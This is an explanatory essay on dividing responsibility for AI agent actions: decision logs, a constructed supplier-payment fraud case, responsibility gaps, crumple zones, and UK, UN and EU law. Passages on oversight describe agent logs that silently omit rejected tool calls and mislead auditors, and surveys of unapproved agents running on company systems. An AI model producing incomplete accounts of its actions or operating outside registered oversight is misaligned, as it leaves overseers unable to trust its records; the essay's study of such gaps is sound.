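# Assigning responsibility for AI decisions in advance and keeping the record of them trustworthy

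## Decisions, logs and the dispute that follows a harm

When an AI system refuses a loan, deletes a file or pays a bill, some person or organisation has to answer for the result. Often nobody settles who that is until something has gone wrong, and by then every party has a stake in the answer. A responsibility boundary is the stated line, for a given kind of decision, between what one party answers for and what another does. Parties can draw it ex ante, before the system acts, or argue about it ex post, after it has acted. The later argument usually concerns the records as well. Reinterpretation means giving a past decision a new meaning, reason or author once its outcome is known, whether or not anyone has altered the record.

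*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A company's AI system looks up customer records, then writes and sends an email for a member of staff. A day later the recipient complains that the email contained information the company should have withheld. People then want to know what happened, whether the system followed policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that with most deployed systems, none of these questions can be answered confidently, partly because the logs often lack approvals, retries and handovers between systems.

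### Agents, harnesses and who writes the log

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as making payments, sending emails or changing files, rather than only producing text. Its central part is a model, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines as a learned function from a context (text, images or video) to an output. A layer of ordinary software, the harness, surrounds the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. The term "harness engineering" came into circulation only in February 2026.

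The division of labour between the model and the harness matters for responsibility. A model that "pays" an invoice only produces text requesting a call to a payment tool with certain details. The harness passes that request to the tool, and then money moves. The harness also determines what the model sees and which tools it may call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns reasoning to the model and assigns executing tool calls and logging every step to the harness, so the same software carries out the action and records it.

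An agent usually involves two organisations, a provider that develops or markets the system and a deployer that uses it under its own authority. The EU's AI Act uses both terms. A deployer that uses a model through a provider's paid interface controls the instructions and the safeguards around each call, but not the model's training, its updates or what the provider logs.

A decision log is the stored record of what a system was asked, what it decided, on what basis and under whose authority. Harnesses already record much of this. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a modern harness records the full session: the prompts, the model's reasoning, its replies, and each tool call with its arguments and results. Such a record can be very long and still not show who authorized a decision. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) calls for "decision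 journals" that also record the policy conditions that applied, the sources of the inputs, and any human approval, override or correction.

One weak point of agent logs is who writes them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the log's only writer in every one. The auditor was a language model that had to quote file and line for each verdict. A second model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the last partial credit. The paper also describes an unintended gap in the records of SWE-agent, a popular coding harness that allows the model only one tool call at a time. If a reply contains three, SWE-agent rejects it and has the model try again with one. Every line in the saved record is true, but the record omits both the three calls and the refusal. Dai and colleagues noticed this only because they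 kept a second record outside the harness. SWE-agent's files lacked tool calls on 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Of the 365 records they checked across frameworks, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them SWE-agent's. A reader cannot tell from a record alone whether it is one of the misleading ones.

### A constructed case: the €48,000 payment

In a hypothetical case, a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. One morning a supplier's bank details on file change, and the agent pays that supplier's €48,000 invoice to the new account the same day.

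Version 2 of the firm's payment rule, PAY-3, is in force. It requires a named person to approve any payment over €10,000 beforehand, and the approval must state the amount and the account. Before the transfer, the finance manager, Okafor, sees the amount but no account number in the agent's chat window and clicks "confirm". The money goes to a fraudster. A week later the firm issues version 3 of PAY-3 and says that the agent "only recommended" the payment.

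This can happen without anyone altering the log. It still records the click and the transfer, but their meaning has changed. If the agent only recommended the payment, somebody else must have decided on it, and the most obvious candidate is Okafor. Anyone who now opens the rulebook will also find version 3 and may judge the payment by a rule that did not exist on the day.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a similar case, also constructed. A firm states that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026 its agent sends an attachment to a press address after a confirmation click in the chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no grant for it. A grant is a permission issued before an action, stating who allowed which action and with which details. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the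 firm's policy. According to Zhao, the click shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. It does not show that the user lacked the intention to send, and no record settles what the user understood or who is legally responsible.

The same applies to Okafor's click. It is evidence that someone using Okafor's account agreed to pay €48,000, but not that they agreed to the destination, because the window did not show one.

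### Four senses of "responsible"

People can give different answers to "who was responsible?" and all be right, because "responsible" has more than one sense. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four senses in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

- Role-responsibility is having the task. Approving large payments was part of Okafor's job.
- Causal responsibility is having helped to bring the outcome about. The fraudster did, and so did the agent's transfer and Okafor's click.
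- Legal liability is being open to a sanction in law, such as an order to pay compensation. If the supplier never receives its money and sues, a court decides whether the firm is liable.
- Moral responsibility is being open to blame. Colleagues may think Okafor careless, or they may blame whoever designed a confirmation window without an account number.

Causal responsibility is the easiest to establish. Under the test that Porter and colleagues suggest, something is causally responsible for an outcome if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for that outcome. If the harness would not have paid without a click, the click meets this test, and so do the changed bank details and many other things. Liability and blame require more. For negligence, the most common civil wrong in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care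 and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. A person is to blame only if they could have chosen otherwise, were in a position to foresee the consequences, and fell short of some standard of care.

People often treat a finding of causation as a finding of liability or blame. NHS England advises patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because it is "strongly associated with blame and liability". Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, as long as investigators remember that causation is necessary for liability and blame but never sufficient.

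Having the task does not settle the matter either. On their account, a task is fair to assign if it is clearly stated, suits the context, does not conflict with the person's other duties, and is achievable with the support the person has. PAY-3 gave Okafor the task of approving an account, but the window did not show one. The firm can say that Okafor knew the rule and should have asked for the number, and Okafor can say that the firm's software treated the click as enough. Both statements are true, but they concern different senses of responsibility. The firm is talking about Okafor's task, and Okafor is talking about who deserves the blame.

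An AI agent can bear only some kinds of responsibility: it can have a task and it can be a cause. Porter and colleagues assume that it cannot be liable or blameworthy, which is the prevailing view in law and philosophy. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and they argue that the systems cannot choose not to act as they do. So "the agent did it" may be correct about causation, but people and institutions are left to share the liability and blame. If none of them had enough control or knowledge, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

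### From prediction to execution

The firm's phrase "only recommended" draws on another distinction, between the stages that lead from information to action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In its credit example, a model that only scores an applicant has different legal consequences and risks from an agent that turns the applicant down and records the refusal. The payment passes through all four stages, and each raises its own question.

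| Stage | In the payment | What someone has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The agent treats the new account as the supplier's | Whether the estimate was accurate |
| Recommendation | It proposes to pay €48,000 to that account | Whether the proposal had good grounds and came from a source the firm could trust |
| Decision | Someone or something adopts the proposal | Whether the adoption was a judgement or a reflex, and whether refusal was possible in practice |
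| Execution | The harness calls the payment tool and the money leaves | Whether the actor had the authority, and whether anyone can undo the act |

The right-hand column follows Darapaneni and colleagues, who present it as their own synthesis, not as settled law. They hold that the organisation that delegated the task is responsible for its execution.

The dispute centers on whether a party recommended or decided, because the same event can often be described as either. A party that only recommended is responsible for the grounds of its recommendation, while one that decided is responsible for the choice. The distinction is even harder to draw with software. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a model's text becomes a decision when a planning component adopts it, and an action when the system calls a tool that can change something. In a system that passes the model's text straight to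 the tool, all of this happens in a single event, so there is no separate recommendation.

The firm can argue that a human approved the transfer, since the harness waited for approval and Okafor clicked to give it. But Okafor approved only an amount. No person saw the choice of account, on which the whole loss depended, before the transfer was executed. So although a human may have decided the amount, the agent's recommendation was the decision on the account. This reading fits the facts better than the firm's, and it doesn't depend on Okafor's state of mind.

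European law already contains a version of this reasoning. Darapaneni and colleagues report that in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the score counted as the decision because the lender simply adopted it. They extend the point to ethics, arguing that when a person adopts a recommendation without judgement, whoever answers for the recommendation also answers for the decision. In their invented example, a human reviews about three hundred of a loan-servicing agent's proposals a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each over an eight-hour day. They argue that the lender remains accountable for what the agent then carries out, even though the reviewer approved it.

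### Before the payment and after it

Okafor's case leaves two questions. The first is who should have been named before the payment, and whether for the amount, the account or the transfer. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks for something similar from the developers of the most advanced AI systems, where decisions to release or scale up a model are often spread across committees so that no one is clearly responsible. It calls for a record, made before anyone acts, of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether others could still stop or undo it. The names are recorded so that the decision can be traced to people, not so that one person takes the blame for an institution's failure. A supplier's invoice is a much smaller matter, but the omission was similar, because PAY-3 called for a named person without making that person responsible for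 the account number.

The second question is what would stop the firm, Okafor or the agent's provider from reinterpreting the record once the money was gone. Part of the answer is a tamper-evident log, which lets a checker detect later changes to its entries but does not prevent them. The firm in this case changed no entries. It issued a new version of a rule and used a different word for what the agent had done, so checking the entries would reveal nothing wrong.

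## Arguments for and against naming the responsible party in advance

The firm in the payment case did not ask who was responsible for the choice of account until €48,000 had gone missing. Waiting has an advantage, because an investigator who knows what happened can often make finer judgments than someone writing a rule beforehand. The arguments for naming the responsible party in advance come from moral philosophy, the study of accidents, the economics of precaution and the position of the person harmed, and some are stronger than others.

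### The responsibility gap

People ordinarily hold someone responsible for an act only if that person knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, asked how these conditions apply to machines that learn. They are easy to apply to ordinary machines. The manufacturer's manual sets out what the device will do in normal use, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. An owner who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. The manual is an old kind of responsibility boundary, and it lets both sides know before use who is responsible for what.

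A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement, because nobody can write its manual. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and steers by comparing new ground with old. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth did not command it to. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle chose its route using data it gathered after landing. In another of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but that would not guarantee a short wait for any one journey. Matthias concludes that where nobody had enough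 control over the machine's behaviour, holding anyone responsible would be unjust, and this leaves a responsibility gap.

Naming a party in advance closes the responsibility gap only if a person can become responsible by agreeing to be. Champagne and Tonkens suggested in 2015 that someone of high military or political standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for everything an autonomous military robot does, even if the agreement is their only causal link to its acts. *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) extended the idea to all robots and compared it with the alternatives. A person who volunteers before any harm writes a blank check, while one who volunteers afterwards is a martyr. A person on whom others impose responsibility is framed if they do so beforehand and a scapegoat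 if they do so afterwards. Champagne and Tonkens argue that the blank check is the fairest of these because the person accepts it freely and before anyone knows of a bad outcome. The signer also has some connection to the harm, since the robot would not have run if nobody had vouched for it.

The gap may be narrower than the examples suggest. Matthias himself accepts that a lift manufacturer could be held responsible for selling a lift without a proper warning of its dangers. He also notes that society already spreads the cost of some losses that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance. A prior agreement is therefore only one of several ways to decide who bears such a loss.

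### The moral crumple zone

A more practical argument for naming the responsible party in advance is that blame otherwise tends to fall on the nearest human, as Elish (2019) observed in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can absorb the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it, so that the technology still looks sound.

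One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and workers had mistakenly left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. The managers, who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, received less attention.

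Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's built-in safety features were off whenever Uber's system was driving. They also cited the driver's failure to brake in time. Prosecutors eventually charged the driver with negligent homicide.

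Elish chose these cases to illustrate a concept, so they do not show how common the pattern is, and she also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error that the technicians had no way of seeing. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already blamed the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they could see that something was wrong.

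Aviation is evidence against the view that naming the responsible party in advance prevents misplaced blame. For decades, US regulations have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, and courts have upheld the rule. Yet pilots are among Elish's main examples of people who absorb misplaced blame. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning later stopped because the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and the warning resumed whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. One typical news report mentioned this well after the pilots' confusion.

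Assigning responsibility in advance can create a crumple zone, where someone takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, as easily as it can prevent one. It protects people only if the person who has to answer for a decision could also have changed it.

### Incentives and the cheapest precaution

A party that knows it will answer for a harm has a reason to prevent it. Champagne and Tonkens count this deterrent as a main advantage of the blank check, because anyone about to switch on a robot has to weigh the prospect of punishment as well as the danger to others. They acknowledge that accepting responsibility does not steer an autonomous robot afterwards, so the deterrent affects only the decision to switch it on.

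The incentive does the most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) made the idea standard in the economics of law, called this party the cheapest cost avoider. The argument assumes that the parties know about the assignment and respond to it, and that at least one of them can take a precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

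Invented figures for supplier payments illustrate this. Suppose that one large payment in 2,000 goes to a fraudster and that each fraud costs €48,000, an expected loss of €24 per payment. If Okafor phoned every supplier before confirming, at about €15 in working time, and a call always exposed the fraud, the calls would save the firm more than they cost. But suppose that only one payment in 50 follows a change of bank details, and that every fraud is among those. For €3,000, the firm could have the harness hold just these payments until someone has called the supplier. Spread over 1,000 payments, that is €3 each, plus 30 cents for the calls. This prevents the same losses for about a fifth of the price, but Okafor cannot change the harness. On these figures, making the firm, or a provider that maintains the harness, responsible for the account produces the most safety for the money.

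Naming someone in advance can also give them too strong an incentive to avoid blame. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. A finance manager who personally answers for every misdirected payment may delay all payments. The paper proposes judging people on whether they decided properly given what was known at the time, not on how the decision turned out. This reduces the temptation to be overcautious but doesn't remove it.

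### Whom the affected person can challenge

The person harmed by a decision usually knows little about the organisation behind it, and a right to complain is of little use to someone who cannot tell who has the power to change the outcome. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* measures accountability by whether the affected person can contest the decision, get an explanation and compel a correction. It cites a claim-review system at the US health insurer Cigna, which reportedly let company doctors reject many claims at once, so that each took them about 1.2 seconds. Cigna sent patients a vague letter, and they had to appeal before they could dispute the decision.

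A doctor formally denied each claim, so Cigna could have put a name on every letter. That would have helped patients little unless the doctor had the time and authority to reopen the case. Public bodies face a related problem. Santoro (2026) points out in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that residents take their complaints to elected officials, although the choices that mattered were made earlier, when the system was designed and authorised. Outsiders need a contact with the power to put things right, and that will often be an organisation. The supplier waiting for its €48,000, for example, needs an answer from the firm and doesn't particularly need Okafor's name.

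### A record with a named owner

*Who Can Say No?* turns several of these concerns into a procedure for AI laboratories. Before anyone acts, the record should set out the evidence, the challenge, the decision and the chance of undoing it. A fifth stage covers what happened afterwards. The decision's owner must be a person with real authority, not a committee or job title. The challenger should be someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead.

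A supervisor, meaning an independent team inside the laboratory with outside funding and the power to halt certain actions, reads the whole record. The public reads a summary that states that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Only the supervisor sees the evidence and the challengers' names, so that junior staff can object without being punished for it. But the record names anyone who overrode a warning. Any other omission from the summary needs a stated reason and a time limit. No laboratory has yet described an outside supervisor with the power to stop anything, so one of the record's main readers is missing.

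The proposal also covers organisations that only use AI, such as banks and hospitals. Each AI agent would be listed on a register with a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. The need for such a register may be considerable. In a 2026 survey, 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running on their systems, and only about a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough.

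Nobody has yet tested the scheme. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Much of the paper's support for the scheme comes from analogies with surgeons, pilots, auditors and other professionals who sign for their decisions. The paper also mentions that this practice failed when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen signed the accounts of Enron, an energy company that then collapsed in a fraud scandal.

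### Signatures without judgement

A named person may sign off on a decision without having judged anything. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a recruiter who works from an AI system's ranked shortlist. The system learned to predict a "high performer" from the firm's past hiring. The recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm can say exactly who approved each candidate. But she never examined the definition of merit built into the data, and by the time the list reached her, the question of whom to hire and why already looked settled. Walton argues that calling her responsible comes close to scapegoating, because she controlled the decision without judging its terms. Better systems may make this worse, since a good track record makes it reasonable to stop checking.

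Walton's remedy is to look for judgement at five points: the ends the system serves, the standards its outputs must meet, the checking of those outputs, the decision to act on them, and the final form that someone answers for. Different people may supply the judgement at each point, so the recruiter could answer for accepting a candidate, and whoever chose "high performer" as the target could answer for that choice.

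This objection defeats a scheme that only collects names. It is weaker against a scheme that requires evidence and a challenge before the decision, because a signer who must reply to a challenge has to think about it. But someone can write up the challenge after the decision or treat it as a formality, so this answer to the objection depends on whether anyone checks how decisions change. *Who Can Say No?* asks for the number of decisions that changed after a challenge.

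### Responsibility without foresight

The next objection to the blank check is that nobody can sensibly accept responsibility for what a system does if nobody could foresee it. Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that their view departs from the mainstream, and they quote the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who holds that blame is not appropriate without fault. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener agrees with them that people can take on moral responsibility by declaring that they do, but denies that a declaration can make a faultless person blameworthy. Champagne and Tonkens answer that indirect fault, accepted by consent, is enough when no other kind is available.

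That answer is unconvincing, and the disagreement is easier to settle if one separates blame from no-fault responsibility. Blame requires fault and a chance to foresee the harm. No-fault responsibility is a duty to explain, repair or pay, which a person or organisation can take on without foreseeing any particular event. Kiener (2025) defends a moral version, which he calls strict moral answerability. His book starts from a puzzle about a lorry driver like the one the philosopher Bernard Williams made famous, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should condemn the driver, yet it would be strange if he acted as though he had no more to do with the death than a passer-by.

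Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge, such as the fact that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, because it cannot rule out an error in a particular case. That is a good reason not to blame the manufacturer for the error. But an insurer needs only such frequencies to price the risk, and a firm can use them to decide whether to promise compensation. The promise needs limits, such as a kind of decision, a maximum sum and an end date, or the party does not know what it is accepting. So the blank check can be an undertaking to answer for errors and pay compensation, but not consent to blame or punishment.

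### Many hands

Harm from an automated system usually has many contributors, so naming one person gives a false picture of how it happened. Santoro describes a hypothetical city that buys a platform to coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets. Officials later approve an update that lets the platform set its own intermediate goals. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and police are sent where earlier patrols recorded the most incidents, so they record even more there. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain the trade-offs. Whoever reviews the outputs at the end is too late to affect the choices of data and objectives that produced them.

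*AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* argues that many people are typically responsible for a harm caused by AI, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many of them. If so, the number of people involved is a reason to name them early, when each can be named for the part they control and the others are still easy to identify. One person can also serve as the point of contact for outsiders, but it would be a mistake to treat that person as the whole cause. *Who Can Say No?* accepts that a complex failure will not always trace back to one decision or one person, however good the record.

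### Boundaries that go out of date

Responsibilities assigned before a system is used are based on the system as it was then. After an update, Santoro's city platform was making choices that officials had previously made themselves, and a list of responsibilities from the original purchase would not have covered those choices. An outdated list can do more harm than no list, because the firm can use it to blame someone whose job has changed.

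The reply is to give boundaries an expiry date and decide in advance which changes reopen them. The agent register provides the expiry date. Santoro proposes thresholds that trigger human review or pause the system when its results leave the expected range. These measures catch announced updates and visible changes in results, but they are less effective against gradual changes in how people use a system, such as staff coming to treat a suggestion as an instruction without anyone deciding they should. A boundary that covers a kind of decision, such as any change to a supplier's account, stays useful longer than one that covers a named piece of software, because it still applies when a new version takes over the decision.

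### Naming someone for Okafor's payment

Okafor's case can be explained without a responsibility gap, because diverting a supplier's payment by changing its bank details is a familiar fraud. Someone at the firm could have foreseen it, even if nobody could predict how the agent would handle a particular invoice. The worry about crumple zones fits much better, because Okafor's click was the last human act before the loss and the window did not show the account. If PAY-3 had named Okafor in advance as responsible for the whole payment, the firm would have had a stronger case against Okafor, but the fraud would have been just as easy.

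The arguments about cost and control support dividing the responsibility. Okafor could be responsible for the amount, which the window did show. Whoever maintains the supplier file could be responsible for the account and have a duty to confirm changes by phone. The agent's registered owner could be responsible for what the harness pays without a further check, including payments to an account that changed the same morning. The firm as a whole could accept no-fault responsibility to the supplier for paying the invoice.

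Blame would remain a separate question. Okafor may deserve some of it for not asking where the money was going, since the rule required the approval to state an account. Whoever approved a confirmation window that didn't show the account probably deserves more, because that person had time to think about the design, while Okafor saw it in the middle of a working day. Assigning responsibility in advance settles matters inside the firm, but it binds the bank, the provider and the supplier only where a statute or contract gives it effect.

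## Laws and contracts that divide responsibility before use

Legislators have gone furthest with driving, where they have begun to divide responsibility between people and software in advance. Unlike a rule such as PAY-3, which binds only the firm's own staff, a statute also binds the police, the insurer and the injured cyclist, even though they never agreed to it.

### Automated driving in Britain

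The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* starts with a test of whether a vehicle can drive itself. A vehicle passes only if its maker designed or adapted it so that a feature can drive it safely and legally, with no one controlling it or watching the vehicle or the road in order to step in at once. A system that needs a supervisor fails the test, and the supervisor keeps the ordinary duties of a driver. Such a law would not have protected the safety driver in the Arizona crash, because watching the road was her job.

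A vehicle that passes can receive government authorisation, which sets the boundary of responsibility. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a barristers' guide, lists what the authorisation must specify: the self-driving feature, how people engage and disengage it, and the locations and circumstances in which it may drive. The authorisation must also specify whether the feature works with or without a person on board who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge.

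Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives in automated mode. In most cases this will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer. The entity must be of good repute and financially sound, so a shell company could not qualify. For vehicles that need nobody on board, a separate licensed operator handles everything except the driving, according to the glossary in *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing by the British transport-safety council PACTS.

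The user-in-charge is someone who sits in the vehicle, in a position to control it, while the self-driving feature is on and they are not controlling it. That person commits no offence if the vehicle drives illegally, for example by running a red light. The immunity also covers the vehicle's signals and lights. It doesn't cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so someone who is drunk or unlicensed can still be prosecuted. The user-in-charge also remains responsible for matters such as the vehicle's roadworthiness.

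Responsibility is hardest to divide at the handover. When the feature meets something it cannot deal with, the vehicle issues a transition demand, which gives the user-in-charge a set time to take control. Someone who ignores the demand loses the immunity when the time runs out. Someone who obeys it may take over a car that is already speeding or halfway into the wrong lane. The Act therefore extends the immunity slightly past the handover, protecting the new driver from prosecution for what the automated driving caused unless their own conduct since taking over has fallen below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This addresses the crumple zone that Elish described, in which the last human to touch the controls gets the blame for what happened before.

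People injured by an automated vehicle can still be compensated when there is immunity from prosecution. CMS's guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that civil claims go to the vehicle's insurer under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Victims don't need to prove a defect in the software. The insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Secretary of State can also order regulated companies that break the rules to compensate road users who suffer loss, or even "annoyance", as a result.

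Little of this has taken effect. The official legislation site still marks the sections on authorisation and on the user-in-charge as prospective, meaning ministers have not yet brought them into force. Carrilho reported in September 2026 for the compliance site Net Zero Compare that the government was aiming for full implementation in 2027, after further regulations. No British court has yet tested whether the immunity holds in the seconds around a handover.

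### A recorder for the handover

A rule that shifts responsibility from the car to the driver during a journey is useful only if someone can establish afterwards when the shift happened. UN Regulation No. 157, an international technical standard in force since 2021, addresses this problem for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and brake by themselves on motorway-like roads. It first covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation requires vehicles with such a system to carry a data storage system for automated driving, a recorder separate from the "black box" that captures speed and braking around a crash.

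The recorder logs changes of control and the events around them. It records when someone switches the system on, when it goes off, and whether the driver pressed the button, turned the wheel or used a pedal to switch it off. It also records each transition demand and its cause, such as a planned motorway exit, an unexpected obstacle, or a driver who has unbuckled or stopped responding. Emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures are logged too. Each entry has a date and a time to the second. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation, and investigators must be able to retrieve it after a crash.

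The regulation also says that if the driver does not respond to a transition demand, the vehicle may begin a manoeuvre to stop safely, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started, except in an emergency or a severe failure. A driver who took control four seconds after the demand started and crashed within the next second can therefore show that the car had issued the demand and how little time there was to respond.

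The record establishes whether the driver or the system had control, but not whether either drove well. It still resolves a kind of dispute that would otherwise depend on the accounts of a shaken driver and a manufacturer with an interest in defending its product. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury had to decide after a fatal crash how to divide the blame between the driver and Tesla, which made his driver-assistance system.

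Driving is also an easier case than most office work. Control of a car passes as a whole between the driver and the automated system, so a single entry can record the change. In the payment to the fraudster, different parties controlled the amount and the account at the same time, so a recorder for payments would need an entry for each.

### Provider and deployer under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, a defined list that includes AI used to screen job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or mark exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The high-risk duties have been enacted but do not apply yet.

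The provider of a high-risk system carries most of the duties. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, write the technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and put it through a conformity assessment. The provider must also correct a system that turns out not to comply.

The deployer has fewer duties. It must use the system according to the provider's instructions, make sure that the input data suit the purpose as far as it controls them, monitor how the system performs, and suspend its use and tell the provider if a serious risk appears. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that gives this job to an untrained clerk with no power to stop the system has not met this duty, even if the clerk approves every output. Both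 the provider and the deployer must also keep logs.

Article 25 sets out how a deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties. It happens in three ways.

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. Here the parties may agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, in a way that the original assessment did not foresee, and the system remains high-risk.
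- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third applies to organisations that may never have thought of themselves as developers. A firm that buys a general-purpose assistant for drafting letters and then uses it to rank job applicants has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of the ranking system. The original provider no longer has that role, but it must still give the firm the information and technical access it needs to comply. It has no such duty if it clearly specified beforehand that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A prohibition in the terms of use, which customers tend to skim, can therefore leave the firm without that help.

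This handles outdated boundaries better than an expiry date, because it ties the change of responsibility to what the deployer does. But it works only when someone can identify the change. If recruiters gradually stop reading applications and start following a ranking that the firm introduced as background information, the system's purpose has arguably changed, but nobody decided to change it on any particular day.

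Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The fines do not go to the person harmed, and the AI Act creates no right to compensation, so an injured person has to claim under other law.

### Whom an injured person can sue over defective software

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, governs liability for some injuries. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its 1985 predecessor, which still covers older products, was written with physical goods in mind, and lawyers argued for decades about whether software counted as a product. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a device or runs on a remote server. It does not cover free and open-source software that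 developers supply outside a commercial activity.

The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. The list of possible defendants is long so that claimants can find someone to sue in a European court. Suppose an AI controller overheats a home boiler and the house burns down. The owner can sue the boiler's manufacturer. If the defect was in the controller, and the manufacturer built it in or authorised its connection, the owner can also sue the controller's maker. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the owner can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the owner can sue the company that stored, packed and shipped the boiler. If nobody on this list is based in the EU, a retailer can be liable if it fails to identify one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The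 same applies to some online marketplaces. Defendants who are liable for the same damage are each liable for all of it.

The directive also treats as a manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Article 25 is similar, but it imposes regulatory duties, while the directive leaves the modifier open to claims for damages. An organisation that only uses a system as supplied is not liable under the directive.

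Contracts cannot exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, bodily or medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It does not cover property or data used only for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial loss, so an applicant whom a defective AI system wrongly rejects for a loan has no claim under it.

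The European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people who sue over fault under national law. These claimants often struggle to show how someone's carelessness led an opaque system to cause harm. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement among the legislators, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. These claims therefore still depend on each country's own law of negligence and contract.

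### "Solely responsible"

Most businesses that use AI agents depend on the provider's standard terms to divide responsibility. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law-firm briefing, warns that these terms often leave the customer with the risk of what the agent does. Unless the customer negotiates hard, suppliers offer the software "as is", disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and reliability, and state that customers should not rely on its outputs. For a chatbot, that last term means checking the text before using it, but an agent's outputs are actions, so the customer agrees not to rely on the work it bought the agent to do.

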